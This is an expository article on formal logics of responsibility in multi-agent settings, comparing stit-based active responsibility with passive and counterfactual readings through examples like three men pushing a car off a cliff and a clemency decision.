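# Causal and agentive responsibility in formal models of AI agents: how logics attribute outcomes to individuals and groups

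## Two senses of responsibility and the models behind them

Formal theories of responsibility define mathematically when an outcome counts as the doing of a particular agent or group. They belong to logic and computer science and have roots in moral philosophy and legal thinking about causes. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. The definitions matter most when several agents act at once, because the outcome then depends on the combination of their choices. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, argue that an artificial agent should be able to work out its own responsibility and that of others, both after the fact, so that it can repair damage, and beforehand, so that it does not expose itself or anyone else to blame.

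In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) use an example to show why it is hard to decide who is responsible for an outcome. Three men push a heavy car off a cliff, but moving it takes only two of them.

Each of the three men, Adam, Ben and Carl, can correctly say that his push alone would have done nothing, and that the car would have fallen without him because the other two were enough. Yet the car did not fall by itself, and Parker and colleagues share the common intuition that each man is at least somewhat responsible. Philosophers call this overdetermination because the agents did more than the outcome needed, so no single action was necessary for it.

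### Causal, agentive and moral responsibility

Parker and colleagues distinguish two senses in which Carl can be responsible for the fall. He is causally responsible if his actions were in some way a causal factor in it, and agentively responsible if he also knew that his actions would or could lead to it. The phrase "in some way" is vague, and much of the literature consists of competing attempts to make it precise.

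Someone who acts in ignorance can be causally responsible for an outcome without being agentively responsible for it. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) describes a driver approaching a crossing where schoolchildren are walking. A terrorist has hacked the car and remotely swaps the functions of the brake and the accelerator, so when the driver presses the brake, the car speeds up. The driver is causally responsible for the car's failure to stop, because pressing that pedal kept it moving, but did not know the pedal would have this effect.

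The 2023 definitions follow *A Logical Analysis of Responsibility Attribution* (Lorini, Longin and Mayor, 2014), which presents a logic of how people ascribe responsibility to themselves and others, and of related emotions such as guilt, pride and moral disapproval. What a person knew, and when, directly affects these emotions, and the 2014 logic has separate operators for knowledge at different moments. Ramírez Abarca cites the philosopher Gary Watson's 1996 work as an earlier source for the distinction between the two senses, and traces Lorini's way of sorting kinds of responsibility to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*.

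Causal and agentive responsibility both differ from moral responsibility, which typically merits praise or blame. Parker and colleagues do not try to formalise moral responsibility, since philosophers disagree widely about its criteria, but they hold that it requires agentive responsibility. Agentive responsibility is not sufficient, partly because its definition does not require the outcome to be bad. If the three men are disposing of a wreck at its owner's request, with nobody below, each may know exactly what his push can do and deserve no blame. Philosophers also ask whether the person acted freely, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists separately from awareness.

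The claim of necessity is more open to dispute. American criminal law recognises negligence, in which a person is unaware of a danger that a reasonable person would have noticed. Anyone who thinks negligent people are blameworthy must either give up the claim or broaden the meaning of "knew". De Giacomo and colleagues make the weaker claim that causal responsibility is necessary for legal and moral responsibility.

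Responsibility can also be forward-looking or backward-looking. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring something about or prevent it, such as a student's duty to hand in an essay by a deadline. "Carl is responsible for the car" has this sense if it means that a garage pays him to look after it. Backward-looking responsibility concerns something that has already happened, as when a judge asks who committed a murder. Causal and agentive responsibility are both backward-looking. Carl can be responsible for the fall even if only the garage's watchman had a duty to look after the car and he never touched it.

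Attribution and anticipation both concern backward-looking responsibility, though anticipation is easily mistaken for the forward-looking kind. Attribution means deciding, after the car has fallen, who was responsible. Anticipation means working out in advance that a plan could make one responsible, as Carl does when he considers, before he pushes, what he might later have to answer for.

### Joint actions, histories and outcomes

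A model of the car case starts with a finite set of agents and the actions open to each, here pushing and waiting. A joint action consists of one action for each agent. Three agents with two actions each have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint actions.

| Joint action | Adam | Ben | Carl | Does the car fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (what happened) | push | push | push | yes |
| 2 | push | push | wait | yes |
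| 3 | push | wait | push | yes |
| 4 | wait | push | push | yes |
| 5 | push | wait | wait | no |
| 6 | wait | push | wait | no |
| 7 | wait | wait | push | no |
| 8 | wait | wait | wait | no |

The table contains every combination, which is a substantive assumption that logicians call independence of agency. It means that no agent's choice can take away an option that another agent has at the same moment. The men also choose without seeing each other's choices. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, express this by treating a whole row as a single action, called "tick", with one slot for each agent's move.

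Each new agent with two options doubles the number of rows in a table like this, so ten pushers would need 1,024. Parker and colleagues therefore use rules instead of a table. A rule specifies when an agent's action makes a basic fact true or false, and the conditions can include what the other agents are doing at that moment. The only rule needed for Adam is that his push makes the car fall if Ben or Carl pushes. Adding similar rules for Ben and Carl reproduces the whole table.

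Most real cases take more than one step. A state is a list of the basic facts that hold at a given time, and a history is a finite sequence of states together with the joint actions that led from one to the next. The car case has a one-step history in which the car starts on the road, all three men push, and the car falls. If the men acted in two rounds, each would have four possible sequences of actions, and together they would have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 joint plans.

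A plan fixes an agent's actions in advance, while a strategy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far, for instance "wait, then push in the second round if Ben pushed in the first". The two are equivalent when there is only one round. Over several rounds, the difference matters for blame, because a history records what everyone did but not what they would have done if someone else had acted differently. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that more than one strategy may fit the same history. For example, the history doesn't show whether Ben would have carried on if Carl had walked away after the first round. An account of responsibility that depends on the answer needs a further assumption about Ben.

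The outcome is a formula, a statement that is true or false of each history. The language of Parker and colleagues has "not", "and", and operators for time, which mean "at the next step", "until", "eventually" and "always". For example, "the car eventually falls" is true of the histories that start with joint actions 1 to 4. Formulas can also mention actions. "All three men push" is true only of joint action 1.

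The wording of an outcome can change who counts as responsible for it. If Carl had waited, the car would still have fallen, but the three men would not all have pushed. A definition that depends on what Carl could have prevented will treat "the car fell" and "all three men pushed" differently, though both are true of the same events. So the person who builds the model has to choose the formula for the outcome before anyone applies a definition.

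### What a coalition's actions suffice for

In this literature, a coalition is any set of agents, including the empty set. Its members need not know each other, share a plan or be organised. For example, Adam and Ben form a coalition, and so does Carl alone.

The actions of a coalition *J* in a joint action *a* suffice for an outcome if the outcome occurs whatever everyone else does. This means that, from the same starting state, every joint action in which the members of *J* act as they do in *a* leads to that outcome. In the car example, a coalition's actions in joint action 1 suffice for the car to fall if it falls in every row where the coalition's members act as they do in joint action 1.

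| Coalition | Rows left | Do its actions suffice for the fall? |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1 to 8 | no |
| Carl | 1, 3, 4, 7 | no, because of row 7 |
| Adam and Ben | 1, 2 | yes |
| Adam, Ben and Carl | 1 | yes |

Adding a member to a coalition can only strike out more rows, so a coalition whose actions suffice for an outcome still suffices after it grows. When each joint action has exactly one result, the set of all agents suffices for whatever happened, because only the actual row is left. The empty coalition fixes nobody's action, so it suffices only for outcomes that occur in every row, which are the inevitable ones. Parker and colleagues give the example of the sun rising in the morning, for which no agent is responsible under their definitions.

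Sufficiency alone is a poor test of responsibility. If a fourth man stands by and does nothing, the coalition of all four still suffices for the fall. Definitions that use sufficiency therefore add a condition to exclude him, but they differ on which one.

The same idea is central to stit logic, named after "sees to it that". An agent's choice narrows the possible futures, just as Carl's push narrows eight rows to four. The agent sees to it that something is the case when it is true in all the futures that remain. For a group, the remaining futures are those compatible with every member's choice.

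These models are deliberately coarse. The table does not record whose hands reached the bumper first or whether Carl's shoes were slipping on the gravel. Any definition that uses only the table must therefore assign responsibility the same way in all such variants, unless the modeller splits the event into finer steps.

### What an agent knows

In standard epistemic logic, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every state the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Suppose Carl cannot tell in the fog whether the road ends at a cliff or in a meadow. If it ends in a meadow, the car does not fall no matter who pushes. Carl therefore does not know that two pushes will send the car over, although in fact they will. In the model of Parker and colleagues, each agent has a set of starting states it considers possible, which always includes the actual one.

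Even on a clear day, Carl does not know what the other two will do. Lorini, Longin and Mayor distinguish three moments at which to assess an agent's knowledge, and the car case shows how they differ.

| Moment | Joint actions still possible for Carl | What he knows about the fall |
|---|---|---|
| before he chooses | 1 to 8 | it could happen |
| after he chooses to push, before he learns the others' choices | 1, 3, 4, 7 | it could happen |
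| after all the choices are public | 1 | it happens |

Ramírez Abarca uses the Latin labels *ex ante*, *ex interim* and *ex post* for knowledge at these points. Parker and colleagues define agentive responsibility by the middle point, when an agent has chosen its own action but does not yet know the actions of others. Carl then knows that his push could end with the car over the cliff, but not that it would, since row 7 is still possible. The model has no probabilities, so the fact that the car falls in three of his four remaining rows does not mean that the chance is three in four.

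Knowledge in this sense can be incomplete but never mistaken. This fits Carl in the fog, who knows he is uncertain, better than the driver with the swapped pedals, who falsely believes the pedal will stop the car and has probably never thought about sabotage. The model can represent the driver's situation only by including the sabotaged car among the states the driver cannot rule out. This is formally correct, but it does not distinguish someone who has never thought of a danger from someone who has thought of it and is unsure.

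### Clashing vocabulary

Authors in this field use the same terms in different senses, and "causal responsibility" is the most confusing of them. De Giacomo and colleagues apply it to definitions that depend on an agent's choices and abilities. In their running example, a robot has to look after a plant. The robot does not water it, no rain falls, and the plant dies. They count the robot as causally responsible, at least in a minimal sense, because it could have saved the plant by watering it.

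Karimian and colleagues warn that this usage may lead to confusion. They call definitions based on choice and ability "strategic" and keep "causal" for actual causation, which means finding the causes of an observed effect among the events that took place. If a doctor stays away and a patient dies, they call the responsibility strategic, because staying away was a choice but doing nothing is not an actual cause. If one prison guard loads a gun and another shoots an inmate with it, both guards' actions can be causes of the death. Under this terminology, the robot's responsibility for failing to water the plant is also strategic. The disagreement over the robot is therefore partly about wording, and a reader comparing the two papers has to check which sense each one uses before concluding that their results conflict. It is simplest to use "causal responsibility" broadly, for conduct that was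 a factor in the outcome by whatever test, and "actual causation" for the narrower idea.

"Counterfactual responsibility" also has more than one meaning. It often means that the outcome occurred although the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the term for an agent in a coalition whose strategies guarantee the outcome but would not guarantee it without that agent. Parker and colleagues call the corresponding condition on plans "contributive responsibility". An agent can meet this condition without having been able to prevent the outcome alone.

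A survey by Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), *Responsibility of AI Systems*, divides the field differently, into event-oriented work, which traces an outcome to the events that caused it, and agent-oriented work, which starts from what groups of agents were able to do. They also set aside the phrase "responsible AI", which usually refers to how designers and users handle issues such as privacy and bias, not to who brought about a particular harm.

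The logician Jan Broersen sorts responsibility by the agent's state of mind, drawing on the levels of guilt in criminal law. Causal responsibility means that the agent was the material author of the outcome. Informational responsibility requires that the agent also acted knowingly, and motivational responsibility requires that it acted both knowingly and intentionally. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) presents these categories as an extension of the distinction between causal and agentive responsibility. Informational responsibility is closest to agentive responsibility, but "knowingly" is stricter than "knew that it could happen". For example, on a clear day Carl knows that his push could send the car over the cliff, but he does not knowingly make it fall.

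## First view: responsible for what you make certain

On one account of causal responsibility, called active responsibility, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its own choice made the outcome certain, whatever anyone else did, and the outcome was avoidable. The logic behind this account is stit, which the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff began to develop in 1988. *Where Responsibility Takes You* (Canavotto 2020) explains that computer scientists have powerful logics for what interacting agents can do, such as coalition logic, but that responsibility also depends on what agents actually do, and stit covers both.

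### Moments, histories and choices

Stit treats time as a tree of moments. If two different moments both precede a third, one of them must precede the other. A moment can therefore have many possible futures but only one past.

A history in stit is a complete path through the tree, covering a whole possible course of events, unlike the finite records that Parker and colleagues call histories. Many histories can pass through the same moment. In Canavotto's example, fifty-two cards lie face up on a table and Alice picks the ace of spades. For each of the other cards, there is a history through that moment in which she picks it, but she sat down to play in all of them. Since a statement about the future may be true in one history and false in another, stit evaluates statements at a moment and a history together.

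The actions open to an agent at a moment partition the histories passing through that moment into cells, with each history in exactly one cell. Alice's partition has fifty-two cells, one for each card she could take. Taking the ace of spades confines the future to one cell, but that cell still contains many histories, because her choice does not determine which card her opponent will take or whether a neighbour will ring the doorbell.

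These partitions must meet two conditions. First, if two histories stay together until some later moment, no agent can choose between them now. Second, the agents must be independent, which means that any combination of cells, one from each agent's partition, must share at least one history. The eight-row car table also satisfies this second condition.

The basic operator is called Chellas stit, after the logician Brian Chellas. At a given moment and history, "*i* sees to it that *p*", written [*i*]*p*, is true if *p* is true in every history in the cell that *i* has chosen. Oddly, this means that when Alice picks a card, she also sees to it that the sun rises, because the sun rises in every history and so in every history in her cell.

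Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, study an operator that avoids this. An agent deliberatively sees to it that *p* if two things hold:

- *p* is true in every history in the cell that the agent has chosen;
- *p* is false in at least one history through the same moment.

Logicians write □*p* for "*p* is settled", meaning that *p* is true in every history through the moment. The deliberative operator holds when [*i*]*p* is true and □*p* is not. Its name comes from Aristotle's remark that people deliberate only about what lies in the future and could be otherwise.

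### Two agents with two actions

Suppose Carl goes home and leaves Adam and Ben with the heavy car, which still takes two people to move. Adam chooses a row of the table below and Ben chooses a column.

| | Ben pushes | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Adam pushes | history 1: the car falls | history 2: the car stays |
| Adam waits | history 3: the car stays | history 4: the car stays |

If both men push, history 1 results. Adam does not see to it that the car falls, because his row also contains history 2. Ben does not either, because his column contains history 3.

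The choice of a group is the intersection of its members' choices, a definition that the philosopher John Horty added to stit in 2001. Adam's row and Ben's column have only history 1 in common, in which the car falls. Adam and Ben therefore see to it as a group that the car falls, though neither does so alone.

Suppose Adam waits while Ben pushes. The car stays on the road in both squares of Adam's row, but it falls in history 1, so it might have fallen. Adam therefore deliberatively sees to it that the car stays. Ben does not, because the car falls in one square of his column. If both wait, each individually sees to it that the car stays. So an agent can be actively responsible by doing nothing, and two agents can each be actively responsible for the same outcome.

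The table also shows what the men can do. In stit, an agent can see to it that *p* if at least one of its cells contains only histories in which *p* is true. Adam can keep the car on the road but cannot send it over the cliff.

Each square here contains a single history, but stit allows more. If a gust of wind might hold the car back even when both men push, the top left square contains two histories, and Adam and Ben together do not see to it that the car falls. Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2013) point out in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* that in Horty's version the choices of all the agents together may leave several outcomes open, so an outcome can occur even though no group, however large, made it certain.

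Independence implies that no agent can see to something that another agent is able to block. Adam, for example, has a row in which the car always stays, so Ben cannot have a column in which it always falls. That row and column would meet in a square where the car both stayed and fell.

One agent also cannot make another do something. For Adam to see to it that Ben sees to it that the car stays, Ben would have to be seeing to it in both squares of Adam's row. The car would then stay in every square of both columns, which make up the whole table, so the outcome would have been settled from the start. Canavotto concludes that independence rules out any non-trivial description of one agent making another act. A model of a robbery, for example, must treat the bank clerk as free to refuse the gunman.

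### Active responsibility for plans

Parker and colleagues carry the deliberative operator over to plans. Given a starting state and a joint plan that the agents have carried out, an agent bears causal active responsibility for an outcome under two conditions:

- the outcome occurs in every joint plan in which this agent acts as it did, from the same starting state;
- at least one joint plan from that state does not lead to the outcome.

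They say that this corresponds to the operator of Horty and Belnap, and one can check this part by part. The starting state corresponds to the moment. Each joint plan generates one history, and different joint plans generate different histories because histories record actions. Grouping the joint plans by what Carl does in them gives Carl's partition. Independence holds because agents can combine their individual plans in any way. The two conditions on responsibility are then the two conditions of deliberative stit.

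Parker and colleagues illustrate the definition with two self-driving vehicles at a junction. If both wait at every step, the first is actively responsible for not having crossed, because it could not cross without moving, whatever the second did. If both drive forward at once, they collide, but the first is not actively responsible for the collision, because the second could have waited.

The best argument for this account is that it handles two common excuses well. "It was bound to happen" is a good excuse if true, and it counts as one under the second condition. "Somebody else might have stopped it" is no excuse for an agent who meets the first condition, since the others could not have stopped it. Adam also cannot escape responsibility for the car's staying on the road by pointing out that Ben was waiting too, because Adam's waiting was enough to keep it there.

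The account also needs little evidence. Parker and colleagues note that testing whether an agent is actively responsible requires knowing only that agent's actions. An investigator who knows what Carl did and what everyone could have done doesn't need to find out what Adam and Ben did.

This view does much less well with the original car case, in which all three men push and two are enough. No man's push alone is enough for the fall, so no individual is actively responsible. Parker and colleagues define active responsibility only for single agents, but Horty's group operator extends the definition naturally to coalitions. Any two men's pushes are enough, and the fall was avoidable, so each pair is actively responsible, and so are all three men together, even though none of them is individually responsible.

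### When someone else could have interfered

The main objection concerns people who could have stepped in but did not. Suppose the car is light enough for Carl to push over the cliff alone. Adam is standing by the open door and could hold the car by pulling the handbrake, but he does nothing while Carl pushes, and the car falls. On this view, Carl is not actively responsible, because his push left open a history in which Adam pulled the brake. If the handbrake had been broken, Carl would have been actively responsible, even though nobody touched the brake in either case.

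Canavotto raises the same objection with the example of a shooter whose arm a bystander could have knocked aside, and traces it to the difference between causing an outcome and guaranteeing it. A person can cause an outcome that others could have prevented, but cannot guarantee such an outcome.

A defender of stit might reply that a finer model would give Carl a way of pushing that guarantees the fall. Independence makes this difficult, because if Carl has such a choice, Adam cannot at the same moment have a choice that holds the car. The modeller must therefore either deny that Adam could have helped or place his opportunity at a different moment.

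The stit definition gives a strange result when Adam acts after Carl. Suppose Carl shoves the car and Adam then has a second to pull the brake. The shove does not make the fall certain, but Adam's failure to pull the brake does. By the stit definition, Adam sees to it that the car falls, and Carl never does. The definition for plans instead judges Adam's whole plan from the starting state. Adam's inaction would have been harmless if Carl had not pushed, so by this definition neither man is actively responsible. The two definitions express the same idea, but they can disagree when events take several steps.

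Canavotto prefers to accept that standard stit applies only where agents act independently of one another, and adds causal notions to the logic to cover other cases.

Another reply accepts the verdict on Carl but holds him and Adam actively responsible as a group, because Carl's push and Adam's inaction together made the fall certain. A weaker notion of responsibility can then apply to Carl as an individual, and Parker and colleagues define two such notions alongside active responsibility. This reply works only if there are other ways to be responsible for an outcome besides making it certain. Even then, the verdict on the group does not distinguish Carl, who pushed the car, from Adam, who stood beside it.

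### Larger groups and idle members

This last problem is worse for groups. If a coalition's actions suffice for an outcome, they still suffice when other agents join the coalition, and the requirement that the outcome was not settled does not depend on who is in the group. So if a coalition deliberatively sees to it that *p*, every larger coalition that includes it does too.

Suppose the fourth man, Dan, stands by and can do nothing to affect the heavy car. Four coalitions of pushers, the three pairs and the trio, make the fall certain. Adding Dan to each gives four more, so half of the eight actively responsible coalitions include a man who had no influence on the car.

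This is harmless if "sees to it" means only "guarantees", because Adam, Ben and Dan's actions together do guarantee the fall. It becomes a problem when one treats the guarantee as responsibility. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, observes that logics of group action tend towards one of two extremes. In nearly all stit logics, if a group brings about an outcome, so does every larger group that contains it, while in logics of "strict joint agency" no larger group does. He argues that neither extreme fits the common-sense notion of group responsibility. In his own logic, a group brings something about only if its subgroups successfully help one another towards it, as when three people lift a piano. A simpler remedy is to count only minimal groups, those that would no longer guarantee the outcome if any member left.

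Khaitovich (2023), in *Fixing Group STIT*, raises a more basic doubt by arguing that not every set of agents is a collective and not every combination of individual actions is a collective act. Stit cannot distinguish three friends who planned to destroy the car from three strangers who happened to push it at the same time.

### Axioms, decidability and complexity

The logician Ming Xu gave a complete set of axioms for the logic of individual agents without operators for past and future, which means that every formula true in all stit models can be proved from them. The axioms consist of ordinary propositional logic and three further principles. In the table, ◇*p* means that *p* is true in at least one history through the moment.

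| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| the standard axioms called S5, for □ and for each [*i*] | the alternatives form a partition; among other things, whatever an agent sees to is true |
| □*p* → [*i*]*p* | every agent sees to whatever is settled, in Chellas's sense |
| (◇[1]*p*₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇[*n*]*p*ₙ) → ◇([1]*p*₁ ∧ … ∧ [*n*]*p*ₙ) | if each agent can see to something, they can all do so at once |

These axioms also serve for deliberative stit, because each operator is definable from the other with the help of □.

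A formula is satisfiable if it is true somewhere in at least one model. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, proved that deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete for one agent, which puts this problem among the hardest whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For two or more agents it is NEXPTIME-complete, which means that the known methods may need time exponential in the length of the formula, or worse. The problem is still decidable, meaning that some algorithm always eventually gives the right answer.

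With three or more agents, however, group stit is undecidable and has no finite set of axioms of the usual kind, as Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) proved in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*. Their proof uses a logic known to be undecidable, in which each point is a list of *n* values and each operator expresses what remains true when one value varies and the rest stay fixed. Group stit can express the same thing by fixing the choices of every agent except one. An algorithm that decided group stit would therefore also decide the other logic, which is impossible.

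Logicians have found several ways round these results, mostly by restricting the language or the models:

- Herzig and Schwarzentruber show that satisfiability is only NP-complete if the groups in a formula are nested, such as Adam, then Adam and Ben, then all three.
- Grossi and colleagues restore decidability by limiting the number of actions open to each agent. Plans of a fixed length built from a finite list of actions meet this condition anyway.
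- Lorini (2013), in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*, gives complete axioms for a logic with past and future in which the only groups are single agents and the group of everyone. In the car case this leaves out the pairs, the smallest groups that made the fall certain.
- Khaitovich keeps the groups and obtains a finite axiom system by adding an "elsewhere" operator and unorthodox rules of proof.

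Undecidability concerns reasoning about all possible models, so it is still possible to work out who was responsible in a particular finite case by going through the table. For large planning problems the table is too big to write out, but Parker and colleagues show that two questions are enough to test for active responsibility. The first is whether any joint plan avoids the outcome, and the second is whether any joint plan does so while the agent acts as it did. The agent is actively responsible if the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no. Each question is an ordinary planning problem of a kind that existing software can tackle.

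## Second view: responsible for what you could have prevented

On the second view, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it occurred and the agent could have prevented it. When Carl pushes the light car over the cliff while Adam stands idle beside the handbrake, both are responsible, because Carl could have prevented the fall by not pushing and Adam by pulling the handbrake. On the first view, Carl is not responsible, which is hard to accept because the car would have stayed on the road if he had left it alone.

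### The principle of alternative possibilities

The view goes back to the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done something else. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle in a 1969 paper, "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility".

Frankfurt stated the principle in order to reject it. In his counterexample, Black wants Jones to do something and has the means to make him do it, but will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible, since Black played no part in what happened. In *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2023) accept that the principle has many exceptions, but they base one of their two notions of responsibility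 on it.

The formal definitions also change the principle. Frankfurt's version gives only a necessary condition for moral responsibility, whereas the definitions make the power to prevent an outcome that then occurs sufficient for a kind of causal responsibility.

Here, "could have done" means only that the model lists the action among the agent's options. In *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types* (2009), which includes a stit analysis of Frankfurt's examples, Bentzen assumes that agents choose freely and looks for a good way to represent this. He concedes that the same models might represent artificial agents whose behaviour is fully determined.

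### Two readings of "could have prevented it"

When several agents act, it is unclear what to assume about the others when asking whether one agent could have prevented the outcome. Parker and colleagues hold the others' actions fixed. An agent bears passive responsibility for an outcome if:

- the outcome occurred;
- the agent had another plan that would have avoided it, given the starting state and what all the others actually did.

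Naumov and Tao ask for more. As Naumov (2026), in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, puts the definition, an agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if:

- the outcome occurred;
- the agent had a strategy that guaranteed its prevention, whatever the others did.

When agents lack information, Naumov and Tao also require the agent to have known which action would have prevented the outcome, which makes their notion partly agentive in those cases.

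A strategy that prevents an outcome whatever the others do also prevents it given what they actually did, so every counterfactually responsible agent is also passively responsible. The example of the heavy car that takes two men to move shows that the converse is false.

| Who pushes | Passively responsible for the fall | Counterfactually responsible for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Adam and Ben, after Carl has gone home | Adam and Ben | Adam and Ben |
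| Adam and Ben, while Carl waits beside them | Adam and Ben | nobody |
| Adam, Ben and Carl | nobody | nobody |

In the middle row, the car would have stayed on the road if Adam had waited while Ben pushed and Carl did nothing. Adam is therefore passively responsible, and so is Ben. Carl is not, because Adam's and Ben's pushes were enough without him. Neither Adam nor Ben could have guaranteed that the car stayed on the road by waiting, since Carl might have pushed in his place, so no individual is counterfactually responsible.

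The first two rows differ only in that Carl is present and could have pushed. His unused option is enough to clear Adam and Ben of counterfactual responsibility, much as Adam's unused handbrake cleared Carl of active responsibility. Passive responsibility avoids this problem because it depends on what the others did, not on what they might have done.

On the other hand, counterfactual responsibility takes more evidence to establish. An investigator has to know what everyone else did, and then determine whether the agent had a plan that would have avoided the outcome. Parker and colleagues show that planning software can be given this question as a single problem, and that deciding it is NP-complete. In a one-round case, counterfactual responsibility depends only on the outcome and on everyone's options. The investigator doesn't need to know what the accused agent did, because if the agent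 had used a guaranteed means of prevention, the outcome would not have occurred.

When all three men push, no individual is responsible under either reading, since no single push was necessary. None of them is actively responsible either, so this is a responsibility gap.

Sometimes only one of the first two views fails. Naumov and Tao discuss an example by computer scientist Joseph Halpern in which company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Who is responsible depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

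| Amount that kills the fish | Whose dumping made the deaths certain? | Who could have prevented the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | neither company's | both companies |
| 80 kg | A's | A |
| 50 kg | both companies' | neither company |

The passive and counterfactual readings agree here. At 120 kilograms, each company's dumping is necessary but not sufficient, so both companies are responsible on the second view and neither is on the first. At 50 kilograms, each company's dumping is sufficient but not necessary, and the verdicts are reversed. Neither view holds any of the three pushers responsible, because each man's push is neither sufficient nor necessary.

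### Which reading the earlier work used

Later authors classify the earlier stit work in different ways. Shi (2024), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, lists Lorini and Schwarzentruber's research on emotions such as regret, along with work by Naumov and Tao, under counterfactual responsibility. De Giacomo and colleagues equate passive responsibility with the idea that something "could have been prevented", which they find in Lorini and Schwarzentruber. Ramírez Abarca describes passive responsibility as allowing an outcome while being able "to some extent" to prevent it, which fits either reading.

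The evidence favours the reading that holds the other agents' actions fixed. Parker and colleagues use this reading, with definitions that follow *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (2014), and De Giacomo and colleagues trace passive responsibility to the same paper. Lorini, a co-author of all three works, also holds the others' actions fixed in his slides on guilt in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents* (2017). He measures an agent's responsibility for breaking a norm by comparing the actual outcome with the best one the agent could have achieved given what the others chose.

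In stit notation, agent *i* is passively responsible for *p* under the fixed reading if *p* is true and the group of all other agents does not see to it that *p*. This means that, given the others' choices, *i* could still have prevented *p*.

### Fixed actions and fixed strategies

Holding the others fixed is more complicated when they react to what the agent does. Suppose Carl and Ben can each push the light car over alone, and Ben has decided to do so if Carl doesn't. Carl pushes, and Ben does nothing. This resembles Frankfurt's example, except that Ben would push the car over himself rather than take control of Carl's decision. Stit cannot represent that kind of control.

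Carl is passively responsible if we hold Ben's inaction fixed, because he could have prevented the fall by waiting. He is not if we hold Ben's strategy fixed, since Ben would have pushed if Carl had waited. Only the first answer matches Frankfurt's intuition that a man who acts for his own reasons is responsible even if someone else stood ready to ensure the outcome. Counterfactual responsibility also conflicts with this intuition, because it does not apply to Carl, who had no strategy that would have saved the car whatever Ben did.

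De Giacomo and colleagues, whose models have one agent facing an environment, define passive responsibility for both kinds of evidence. If the environment's strategy is known, the agent is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome against that strategy. Usually only the history is known, and then the agent is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome against at least one strategy that fits the history. Ben's inaction fits a strategy of never touching the car, against which Carl could have saved it, so on the history alone Carl is responsible. Carl would avoid responsibility only if the model included Ben's resolve among its assumptions about the environment.

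### When agents move in turn

So far, the agents have mostly chosen at the same time, but Shi studies games in which they move one after another. The example is Barry Beach, who was serving a 100-year sentence for murder in Montana. When his lawyer petitioned for clemency in 2014, a state board could either deny the request, which would end the matter, or recommend it to the Governor, who could then grant or refuse it. Beach could go free only if both supported him.

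Shi compares this procedure with one in which the Governor decides first. The table shows who is counterfactually responsible for the result in each case.

| What happens | Board decides first | Governor decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Both support clemency and Beach goes free | both | both |
| The Governor refuses and Beach stays in prison | the Governor | nobody |
| The Board refuses and Beach stays in prison | nobody | the Board |

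The Board and the Governor can each always keep Beach in prison, so if he goes free, both could have prevented it. Only the one who decides second ever has the power to free him, and only after the first has agreed. If the second decider then refuses, they fail to use that power, but if the first decider refuses, nobody ever has it. If the two had sent in their decisions in sealed envelopes, neither could have guaranteed his release, so nobody would be counterfactually responsible for his staying in prison.

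Shi finds out who has such power by working backwards through the tree of possible moves, starting from the outcomes in which Beach goes free. At a point where the Governor chooses, he has the power to free Beach if at least one of his moves leads to such an outcome or to another point where he has this power. At a point where the Board chooses, the Governor has this power only if all the Board's moves lead to such outcomes or points. The Governor is counterfactually responsible for Beach's imprisonment if Beach stays in prison and the actual course of events passed through a point where the Governor had the power to free him. The computation takes time proportional to the number of points in the tree multiplied by the length of the formula, although the tree may be very large.

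Taking turns can also let an agent prevent an outcome that it couldn't prevent if everyone chose at once. In an example from Naumov, two self-driving cars approach a junction, and they collide if both slow down or both keep their speed. If they choose simultaneously, neither can rule out a collision. If the first car chooses and transmits its choice by radio, the second can always avoid a collision by doing the opposite, and only the second is counterfactually responsible if they collide.

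### Seeing to something over several moves

Seeing-to-it is harder to extend to games with turns. Shi considers two existing versions and rejects both as definitions of responsibility.

On one version, an agent sees to an outcome if it follows a strategy that guarantees the outcome. Suppose the Governor secretly plans to refuse clemency, but the Board denies the petition before it reaches him. His strategy guaranteed that Beach would stay in prison, yet he has done nothing. Shi objects that holding him responsible would punish a thoughtcrime. Nobody else could know what he would have done.

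In the other version, called achievement stit, an agent sees to an outcome if its move removes the last possibility of avoiding it. Shi's counterexample is a doctor who neglects a dying patient for six days and on the seventh gives a cure that is certain to work. The treatment removes the last possibility of death, but the doctor does not deserve credit for ensuring the patient's survival, because the patient could have died on any of the first six days.

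Shi therefore combines the two ideas. An agent is responsible for seeing to an outcome if:

- it had the power to guarantee the outcome from the start and never lost it;
- one of its own moves removed the last possibility of avoiding the outcome.

If the Board denies the petition, the Board sees to it that Beach stays in prison. If the Board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses, the Governor sees to it that Beach stays in prison. If Beach goes free, nobody sees to it that he does, because at the start neither the Board nor the Governor could have guaranteed his release.

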